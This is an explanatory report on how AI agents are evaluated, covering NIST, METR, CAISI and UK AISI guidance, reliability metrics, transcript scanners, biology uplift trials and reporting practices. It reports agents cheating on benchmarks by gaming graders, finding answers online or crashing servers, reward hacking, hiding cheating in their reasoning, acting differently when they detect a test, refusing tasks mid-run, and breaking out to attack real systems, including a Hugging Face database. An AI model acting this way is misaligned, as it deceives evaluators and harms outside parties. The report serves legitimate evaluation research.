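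An agent's score depends on its scaffold, its instructions and its sandbox, the closed-off computer in which it works. Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program. It reads the files, runs the program, edits a line and runs it again, perhaps hundreds of times before it submits. It may fail at a repair it could have made if the sandbox lacks a library that the program needs. If the sandbox contains the project's full history, including the later repair, the agent can copy it. When the instructions don't mention the internet, one model may search for the published repair while another works it out, and the first may score higher without being any better at programming.

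The grader can also be wrong. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe tasks whose instructions leave out a file path that the grader looks for, so the test partly measures guesswork. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, blame benchmarks for many failures that people attribute to agents, including cases where a rigid grading script rejects a valid solution. They used AI models to check a benchmark's parts against one another, and a full audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. At that price, evaluators have little reason to skip the check, though a person still has to confirm the faults it finds.

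### What NIST and METR recommend

NIST presents its draft NIST AI 800-2 as guidance for testing both language models and agent systems, but only with automated benchmarks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes standards for agents' behaviour, praises the draft's treatment of agents. The draft treats the scaffold as one of the settings an evaluator has to choose. It also covers limits on tokens, time and cost, and when to stop an open-ended task.

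The same comment criticises the draft for treating an evaluation as a single event. The draft gives no advice on how often to repeat a test or which changes should trigger a new one. This omission matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a company can change an agent's tools or scaffold every week without changing the model, and the old score then describes an earlier version of the system.

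Few official texts give evaluators more detail on testing agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left agent tests out of its July 2026 document, although it says many of the practices in it also apply to them. For scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability, the network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two academic papers, one from Princeton.

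METR (2024) wrote its protocol to test only whether a model could carry out seriously harmful projects without a human doing the hard parts. METR wanted a small team to be able to run the whole evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars.

To combine the results, METR sorted tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level before. The evaluator averages the success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get L. The agent's horizon in hours is then

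H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent's success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and 0 on the last two. This gives an L of about 3.3 and an H of 1.7 hours. METR now fits a curve to the individual tasks instead, but the protocol's other rules are still useful.

One of these rules determines when evaluators have done enough runs. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions if a model's score passes some threshold. If the 95% interval after one run of each task includes the threshold, the evaluator either runs all the tasks again, until the whole interval lies below it, or treats the model as above it. Checking the data repeatedly makes a lucky result more likely, so METR asks for a statistical correction. According to Princeton University researchers, NIST AI 800-2 treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. METR's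 version is stricter because it puts the burden of an unclear result on the developer.

METR also asks someone to read the transcript of every run that did not get full marks, to rule out a problem with the task or the software as the cause. This was a sensible priority in March 2024, when the main worry was underestimating a model's abilities. But it misses agents that get full marks by cheating, and catching them has since become one of the main reasons to read transcripts.

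### Why average accuracy is not enough

The Princeton researchers based their comment on tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with twelve measures of reliability. The measures fall into four groups:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions;
- robustness to reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
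- safety, meaning how often it breaks set limits and how much harm follows.

Two agents that handle refunds can have the same average accuracy of 70% but differ in how predictably they fail. The first might always handle 70 of 100 kinds of request correctly and always fail at the other 30, while the second might have a 70% chance of success on any kind of request. A company can use the first agent safely once it has found the 30 kinds and arranged for a person to handle them, but this doesn't work for the second agent because any request may fail.

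Running each task five times shows the difference between the two agents. The first succeeds all five times on 70% of tasks. The second has a 70% chance of success on each run, so it succeeds all five times on only 17% of tasks (0.7⁵). It would score 99.8% on a hacking test that counts the best of five attempts. The 99.8% figure is the relevant one when a single success is enough, and the 17% when a single failure is too many.

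The researchers found that agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but had trouble when someone phrased a request differently. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The final scores would not have shown this. The researchers found it by having an AI model check each transcript against a list of rules and quote its evidence.

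They also found that faulty grading distorts some of these measures more than it distorts accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When they removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

The comment asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. This would be right for a company that wants to run an agent unsupervised, but it is less clearly right for an office that wants to rank models, because it would usually learn more by spending the same money on new tasks. CAISI's own practice has varied. The SWE-bench Verified logs it searched for cheating had one attempt per task, so nobody could measure consistency from them. The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

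### How often agents cheat

In late 2025 CAISI searched the transcripts of its earlier agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, say an agent cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it. They describe two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives the answer away, such as a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge. Unlike contamination of training data, this can happen even when the task is newer than the model. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

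On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, agents succeeded by finding solutions online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by reading a later version of the code in 0.1% of logs and by getting around the tests in 0.2%. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents are meant to exploit a particular known vulnerability. In 4.8% of logs, they produced the required effect without exploiting it, for example by overloading the server until it crashed.

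Models differed in how often they got around the tests, which an average across models doesn't show. CAISI searched SWE-bench Verified logs from five models on 498 tasks, 2,490 logs in all. OpenAI's o4-mini got around the tests on five tasks, which is 1% of its own logs but 0.2% of the total. The other four models never did. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four successful attempts and o3 for the other. Several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks of the internal CVE-Bench, which has only 15 tasks, so a loophole in one task can raise a model's score by almost seven points.

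CAISI calls its rates lower bounds because people confirmed each success but the search may have missed others. Failed attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in its Cybench search tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the challenge, and none succeeded.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also counts those failed attempts. It treats any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to take a shortcut as cheating. Every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and more capable models did not try more often. UK AISI thinks training methods matter more than ability. Its staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to their knowledge no model has cheated undetected in those results.

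METR uses the term "reward hacking" for much the same behaviour. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported reward hacking in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, its broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because agents could see the scoring code on RE-Bench. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

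| Evaluator | What it counted | Tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solutions found online | Cybench | At least 0.3% of logs |
| CAISI | Solutions from later code | SWE-bench Verified | At least 0.1% of logs |
| CAISI | Solutions that got around the tests | SWE-bench Verified | At least 0.2% of logs |
| CAISI | The same, by o4-mini alone | SWE-bench Verified | At least 1% of its logs |
| CAISI | Success without the intended vulnerability | Internal CVE-Bench | At least 4.8% of logs |
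| METR | Reward hacking by o3 | RE-Bench | 30.4% of runs |
| METR | Reward hacking by o3 | HCAST | 0.7% of runs |

These rates are not directly comparable. CAISI counted only successful cheating and mostly averaged over several models, while METR's figures are for o3 alone. METR's two figures are the clearest reason for caution, since they differ by a factor of more than 40 despite coming from the same evaluator and the same model. CAISI's rates can't be used to rank models either, because CAISI searched old logs in which the choice of models and the number of attempts varied.

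Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. The last figure assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have succeeded as often in the discarded runs as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding runs with cheating if they are rare and, if they are common, adding an AI judge that marks them as failures.

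### What CAISI changed

CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline. In hacking tests, agents may still install software packages and visit approved websites, because CAISI had seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. CAISI is also adopting fixes that CVE-Bench's developers made to their benchmark.

Some of the fault lay in CAISI's instructions. On Cybench, it had not told agents not to look up the answers. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about the vulnerability, even though it considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new prompts put the rules in labelled blocks and keep hints out of them. This also reduced false alarms in CAISI's search for cheating, because the reviewers had clearer rules to apply.

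The search also turned up a problem with comparability, which was that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a setting, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted. CAISI now wants benchmark developers to publish which tools an agent should have and which rules it must follow. This seems to me the most useful of its proposals, because evaluators can copy a written specification exactly, whereas general advice about fair conditions leads teams to choose different settings.

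### Reading transcripts at scale

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave each one to three AI reviewers, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The reviewers reported any cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases where the average was at least 5. Information about the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable, particularly on hacking challenges, where they had often flagged legitimate methods as shortcuts.

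Four months later, this approach became part of a shared guide. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, include 12 people from UK AISI and one each from CAISI and METR among their 20 authors. They illustrate the steps with a Cybench test on which models had done worse than expected:

1. Define the purpose. Here it was to find out whether anything had made the results invalid.
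2. Put the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them. The authors found agents that declined to take a step because it was "too dangerous", or stopped halfway.
4. Narrow the question to something a reader could find in a transcript, in this case signs of refusal.
5. Build a scanner, an automated method of finding those signs. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the authors had an AI model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
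6. Compare the scanner's answers with human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to repeat the runs in which the agent refused.

The sixth step, which takes the most care, is for people to label a sample that includes passes, failures, every category the scanner uses and cases where its answer was uncertain. They should also read transcripts the scanner did not flag, to find what it misses. One careful person can label something objective, such as whether a command failed. For a judgement such as how harmful an answer is, the guide recommends several people, who ideally have not seen the scanner's answers.

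A scanner's rate of agreement with the labels can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner flags 60, of which 45 are correct. It agrees with the labels 98% of the time, but a scanner that flagged nothing would agree 95% of the time. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 75%. Recall, the share of real cases the scanner finds, is 90%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is about 0.82.

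Recall is hard to measure when cheating is as rare as CAISI found. If staff read 300 unflagged transcripts and find no cheating, up to about 1% of all unflagged transcripts could still contain it, which is three times the rate of cheating CAISI found on Cybench. UK AISI avoids this problem by testing its monitor on known examples of cheating, although a monitor may detect those and still miss a new method.

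In the refusal example, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998, but one researcher supplied the labels, and the account lists the scanner as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The figure is better treated as an illustration than as evidence of how well scanners work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more demanding test. Its scanners generally agreed with human graders, but results varied widely between scanners and between the models that ran them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scanner for tool failures did about as well as chance. This variation supports Dubois and colleagues' advice to revalidate a scanner whenever its underlying model changes.

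A scanner also needs enough context. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing context as the most common obstacle, whether the missing part is the instructions, the actions or the outcome. For example, UK AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of models' reasoning about cheating because it did not have their full reasoning.

A model's own account of its actions is poor evidence, even when evaluators have full access. Models in UK AISI's tests often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Evaluators therefore have to check which commands an agent ran and what those commands did.

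Other researchers have started to use the guide. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) followed its seven steps to build a scanner for answers that contradict the reasoning before them. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents the guide as a continuation of its work on cheating, so CAISI wrote down a method that it and its partners already used.

### Models that notice the test

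A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence that the model wouldn't break rules or harm someone elsewhere. Detection matters much less when measuring ability, as long as the model still performs as well as it can.

Dubois and colleagues supply a scanner that checks whether an agent showed awareness of being tested. An AI model reads the whole transcript and answers yes, no or unsure. It also records whether the signs appeared only in the agent's private reasoning, which details made the agent suspicious and what the agent thought the test was for. The guide recommends comparing the rate of apparent awareness in tests with the rate in real use, since an agent that writes software will often use the word "test" for ordinary reasons.

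Evaluators can also remove clues that an agent is being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed only later. But removing clues conflicts with preventing cheating. In its new prompt for CVE-Bench, CAISI tells the agent that its attempt "will be judged a failure" if it takes the wrong route, which makes the rules clear but also reveals that the agent is being judged. That is acceptable in a test of hacking skill, but not in a test of how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

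Evaluators do not yet seem to have an accepted way to correct a result for a model's awareness of being tested. Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test would leave the runs in which it noticed but did not say so. Dubois and colleagues list detecting awareness among the field's open questions, and Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page records a request to NIST for methods to deal with it. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids the problem by studying coding agents in real use. Such studies can show how often misconduct happens, but an evaluator cannot repeat the same situation with another model, or wait for real harm before deciding whether a model is safe to release.

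### Keeping agents inside the test

An agent being tested can also affect people outside the test. During a routine hacking evaluation by UK AISI, agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". CAISI recommends putting clear rules in the prompt so that scoring is fair, but some models break rules they have recognised, so these rules can't replace technical limits on what an agent can reach.

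In another UK AISI evaluation, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. It did not get in, and UK AISI has since strengthened the systems. Checking that each task has a working solution would help here as well as with scoring, because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating.

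*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that an agent inside OpenAI got further, hacking a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation.

Taking agents offline would remove most of this risk, but this isn't possible in every test. In a coding test, evaluators lose very little by installing the necessary packages beforehand and then taking the agent offline, as CAISI has done. A hacking agent without the internet may do worse than a real attacker would, and CAISI's list of approved websites is a compromise for these tests. An agent whose job is online research cannot do its job without web pages, but evaluators could give it a saved copy of the relevant part of the web, which would also let them repeat the test later with the same pages.

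## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

In every test described so far, a model works by itself. A government worried about biological weapons, or a company buying AI for its staff, usually wants to know how much more people can do with the model than without it. A benchmark score doesn't measure this. A model may correctly answer 80% of an expert's questions about a failed experiment and still be of little use to a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask, can't spot a wrong answer and has never used a pipette. The model also adds nothing if the beginner could have found the same answer on YouTube.

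In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to AI, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. Evaluators use the word "uplift" in different ways. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while UK AISI uses the term for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve people.

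### Building a fair comparison

The design of these trials comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the population they want to learn about, then randomly assign each person to an AI group or a control group. If participants chose their own group, the more enthusiastic ones might all choose AI, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of enthusiasm from the effect of the model. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, which researchers can account for statistically. Both groups get the same tasks and the same time to complete them.

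The researchers publicly register a primary outcome, the comparison they will use to judge the trial, before anyone sees the results. This stops them from choosing the most striking of many comparisons afterwards. If 30% of the AI group and 20% of the control group succeed, the uplift can be reported as 10 percentage points or as a risk ratio of 1.5.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues, a team led by the American research institute RAND, asked 16 people who had run such studies what goes wrong. They discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Many of the problems also occur in medical trials, but AI makes some of them worse. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations can affect how they perform. Members of the control group can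 also cheat far more easily than in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot.

The result also depends on what help the control group gets. Some researchers give it only a search engine, while others provide other software or a human expert. The same model will usually seem less helpful when the control group has an expert.

Paskov and colleagues list nine problems and class only one as specific to language models: the model can change during the trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had started to refuse many more requests although its name had not changed, and the old version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version running until the study ends, but researchers can only ask them to do so.

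### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public example is a biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a simple stand-in for the virus. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

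The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups. The statistician used the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers, so that others could check the assignment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

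The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI group | Control group | Risk ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

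P is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Only the third row is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would make the improvement in growing cells at most suggestive.

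Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps, like the flags in ExploitBench, are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. A separate analysis of how far people got on each task put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which seems a fair summary of the evidence on partial progress.

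### What the null result excludes

The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with AI either seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chance of success. The 95% interval for the primary risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control group's success rate is held at 6.6%, that corresponds to a success rate with AI of 1.6% to 17%.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the control group's actual success rate, doubling the odds of success would raise the rate to only about 12%. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the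 effect about one time in four.

They then combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. But it uses much more of the data, and it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none and that a very large one is unlikely.

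The trial gives a better estimate of how many novices succeed with AI than of the ratio between the groups. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%, below the 27% that subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. This could somewhat reassure an official who fears that any student with a chatbot can now do this work, at least for the models of mid-2025.

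The trial's results are only partly reassuring, because some of its conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker and some made it harder. Participants received a working laboratory, did the tasks separately and assembled DNA by a simplified procedure. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. Students paid by the hour may also give up sooner than someone committed to a cause.

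If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that doubles novices' success, it could not use this trial to show that the safeguards are unnecessary, because a risk ratio of 2 lies inside both intervals. Under the rule for unclear results in METR's 2024 protocol, the developer would have to run a larger trial or treat the model as having passed the threshold.

The stricter threshold of 0.005 would make such decisions harder. It protects against false claims that AI helps, which is sensible for a company deciding whether to pay for a product, but in a study of weapons risk, missing real help is the more dangerous mistake. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take roughly 350 people per group at the usual one-sided threshold of 0.05, and about 600 at 0.005. An eight-week laboratory study is unlikely to recruit 1,200 novices. Two other recommendations from Kelly and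 colleagues are more useful here: deciding in advance how large an effect would matter, and reporting an interval that readers can compare with it.

Measuring partial progress, as several of the RAND interviewees suggested, is a cheaper way to get more information. Far more people complete an early step than a whole workflow, so a trial of the same size can detect smaller effects on that step. But evaluators then have to argue separately for the link between early steps and a finished virus.

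### Why the results age

The AI group's models changed during the trial, with GPT-5 available for about the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The result therefore reflects access to the models three companies offered that summer rather than to any single model. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by December 2026 even the newest models tested were about sixteen months old.

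An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model within days, but repeating an uplift trial means finding new participants and paying for another eight weeks. GPT-5.5 was already about 460 points above GPT-5 on CAISI's ability scale in April 2026. Nobody knows how to predict from those points how many novices would succeed with a model's help, which was the reason for running a trial.

Some obstacles in the trial should disappear sooner than others. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held the AI group back when assembling DNA. Better models can fix that, and Hong and colleagues already point to specialised biology systems that make fewer such errors. But better text answers may do little to fix clumsy technique in someone who needs to see how to handle the cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single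 model, probably because videos show this.

Users also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence that practice makes no difference, because struggling participants may have asked more questions.

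A null result goes out of date sooner than a positive one. If the 2025 models had clearly helped novices, one could reasonably expect later models to help at least as much. The trial found no clear effect, so it puts no upper limit on how much later models could help.

A control group that uses the internet without AI also becomes less realistic over time, as AI is built into search engines and office software. A developer might prefer to compare its new model with last year's, which would isolate what the release adds. But a series of small increases can then add up to a large one that no single trial shows, which one of the RAND interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. If each of five releases raises success by 20% over the one before, every trial finds a small effect, yet the fifth model multiplies the original success rate by about 2.5. Including a group without AI in every trial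 would reveal this but would require more participants.

### Developers' trials and the NIST draft

Developers' own trials are harder to judge. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example of published results that omit important details of the method for safety reasons. One of their interviewees complained that readers of such documents often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Hong and colleagues found that earlier public trials mostly involved planning on paper, and that the few in real laboratories, including Anthropic's, were short or had ten or fewer participants.

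The interviews don't fill this gap. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. Teams did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies. Some secrecy is reasonable when a full description would teach someone how to make a virus. It is harder to justify withholding the number of participants, the time they had, the control condition or the model version. The RAND team suggests sharing more of the dangerous details with vetted readers than with the public.

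NIST published its draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is still taking comments. The draft cannot have shaped the work described here, which came earlier. Hong and colleagues' trial had ended fifteen months before. RAND published the first version of its interviews, Paskov, Wei and colleagues' *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), in March, and Kelly and colleagues published their guidelines in May.

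The basic methods are older still. Hong and colleagues registered their protocol, hid group assignments from the assessors, reported intervals and followed the CONSORT standard for reporting medical trials. Official guidance that recommends those practices describes what careful researchers already do. NIST also has less experience of its own with these trials than it had with benchmarks, since none of the four kinds of CAISI test in its March 2026 briefing is an experiment with human participants. But the subject was not new to the office, because Paskov and colleagues list its 2024 draft on misuse risk among the government documents that discuss uplift studies.

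Guidance could get ahead of practice on problems that researchers can't solve alone. A team can register its own trial, but it can't decide which control group everyone should use, and it has little power to make a developer keep an old model running for three months. Paskov and colleagues argue that shared tasks and common rules for control groups require coordination across the field. CAISI already has testing agreements with developers, so it is better placed than most universities to ask them for fixed model versions.

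## What evaluators publish about their tests

Outsiders can judge an evaluation only by what the evaluator publishes about it. The third part of NIST AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators analyse their results statistically and state the uncertainty (3.1), share the evaluation's details and data (3.2), and qualify their claims (3.3).

### A checklist for reports

Researchers at Princeton University quote some of the draft's details in their comment on it. CAISI suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so that readers can see both a model's average score and which tasks it solved. CAISI calls the release of transcripts an emerging practice, which suggests that it did not expect most evaluators to release them yet. It also warns that a margin of error may leave out the effects of prompt format or the test environment. The advice to document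 settings comes earlier in the draft, under Practice 2.1.2.

The Princeton researchers want claims about a model's performance to be tied to a particular use. A model that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to help someone who checks its work, but not to work alone. They also want NIST to say that transcripts are necessary for judging whether an agent is safe, because readers can't tell from a final score whether the agent broke a rule along the way.

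The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers similar ground in a post on a Canadian government site, AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* It describes its proposals as consistent with NIST AI 800-2, but they apply to every kind of evaluation. They also ask evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to decide deliberately what to withhold. Together, the two sources give a checklist of ten items:

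1. the purpose of the test and the use it should inform;
2. the exact version of the model;
3. the settings, including tools, budget, attempts and safeguards;
4. the tasks and how the evaluator scored them;
5. the uncertainty of each result;
6. results for individual tasks;
7. transcripts, or a way for others to get access to them;
8. limits on what the results show;
9. what the evaluator withheld, and why;
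10. the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

Results for individual tasks can change a conclusion. The AAIMES Network gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their confidence intervals overlap, but whether the gap is real depends on which questions each model got right. If the second model solved the same 83 and four more, the gap is 4 points with a margin of error of about 4. If it solved 14 that the first model missed and missed 10 that the first solved, the gap is still 4 points but the margin is about 10. Readers need the individual results to distinguish these cases because the totals are the same in both.

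All ten items are voluntary. NIST uses the word "shall" in a separate draft on AI documentation, AI 300-1, but only to define conformity. Nobody has to adopt that document, but anyone who claims to conform to it must meet its requirements. A short reporting checklist could work the same way, since a reader can see fairly quickly whether a report gives the number of attempts.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

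CAISI published its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, about five months after its draft guidance. The assessment covers security and safeguards as well as ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent with email, calendar and documents.

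| Item | Reported? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Partly | CAISI sets out to assess GLM-5.2 and compare it with earlier models, but names no decision that the results should inform. |
| Model version | Yes | It tested the compressed FP8 version, which Z.ai itself seems to serve, though it gives only product names for the closed models. |
| Settings | Mostly | It describes the scaffold, budgets and safeguards, but not the number of attempts at each task. |
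| Tasks and scoring | Mostly | It describes every benchmark, but not how many tasks PortBench has or how many biology questions it asked. |
| Uncertainty | Mostly | Nearly every capability score has a standard error, without a formula. |
| Individual results | No | The results table has one figure per model and benchmark. |
| Transcripts | No | It neither releases logs nor offers access to them. |
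| Limits on claims | Yes | It warns, for example, that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. |
| What it withheld | Partly | It labels four benchmarks as private or non-public but gives no reasons. |
| Relationship with developers | No | It does not describe the terms on which it tested American models. |

CAISI's reporting is best on the practical details of the test, and some of those details change how its scores should be read. For the three mathematics competitions, CAISI publishes a prompt it got from Z.ai and notes that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 on those tests. But the scores for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 match those CAISI published on 1 May, more than six weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, so CAISI seems to have used Z.ai's prompt for GLM-5.2 without rerunning the others. Because CAISI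 disclosed the prompt's effect, readers can work out that GLM-5.2 would have come last of the five models on all three tests without it.

The description of FrontierScience is useful for the same reason. The benchmark includes open-ended research problems, but CAISI ran only the olympiad questions, which have short answers, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can help with research. CAISI also explains what a score of 44% on PortBench means. It reports the largest share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passed, so a model can score 44% without rewriting any program perfectly. "Largest" suggests that CAISI kept the best of several attempts, but CAISI doesn't say how many there were.

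CAISI also explains how it weights tokens in its budgets. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every input token, whether new or reread, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 150,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones, and rereads its history at every step, bringing its total input to 11 million. It has used 150,000 + 115,000 + 220,000 = 485,000 weighted tokens, just within the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The limit is therefore less strict than it looks beside UK AISI's 2.5 million unweighted tokens. An exact comparison would need the raw counts, which CAISI does not give.

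Two of CAISI's omissions are harder to excuse. Its May suite for DeepSeek V4 included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that model did badly on. CAISI replaced it with ExploitBench in the July suite without explaining why. CAISI also dates the July assessment 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17, 2026". Either one of the dates is wrong or CAISI revised the document without recording what it changed. The market value hardly matters, but readers can't rule out that a score changed too.

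### Reports from UK AISI, METR and developers

UK AISI and METR have each reported details that CAISI left out. UK AISI gave the number of attempts at each hacking task and warned that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models, so readers know which way to correct the result. METR said how long it spent on elicitation. Each disclosure takes only a sentence, and CAISI could add similar ones to its next assessment without revealing anything sensitive.

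Developers' system cards are often far longer than these reports but can still omit how the developer chose the tests. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) examined recent cards from some of the largest developers and found very limited information about why the developers had chosen their benchmarks, whether they had run others without reporting them, and whether test questions overlapped with the training data. Where the cards did justify a benchmark, they mostly cited its popularity.

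Unreported tests matter most because they can make an ordinary model look better than its rivals. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as a competitor, so each has an even chance of scoring higher on any benchmark. The developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the eight with the best results. Its model has an 87% chance of beating the competitor on all eight. Every published score could be accurate, with a proper error bar and a full description of the settings, and readers would still wrongly conclude that the new model is better.

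Developers can also leave whole subjects out of their published results. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI broadly agreed. But CAISI notes that the company published no results of its own for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. An agency that relied on Z.ai's announcement would not have learned whether the model helps people write exploits.

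### Why reports leave things out

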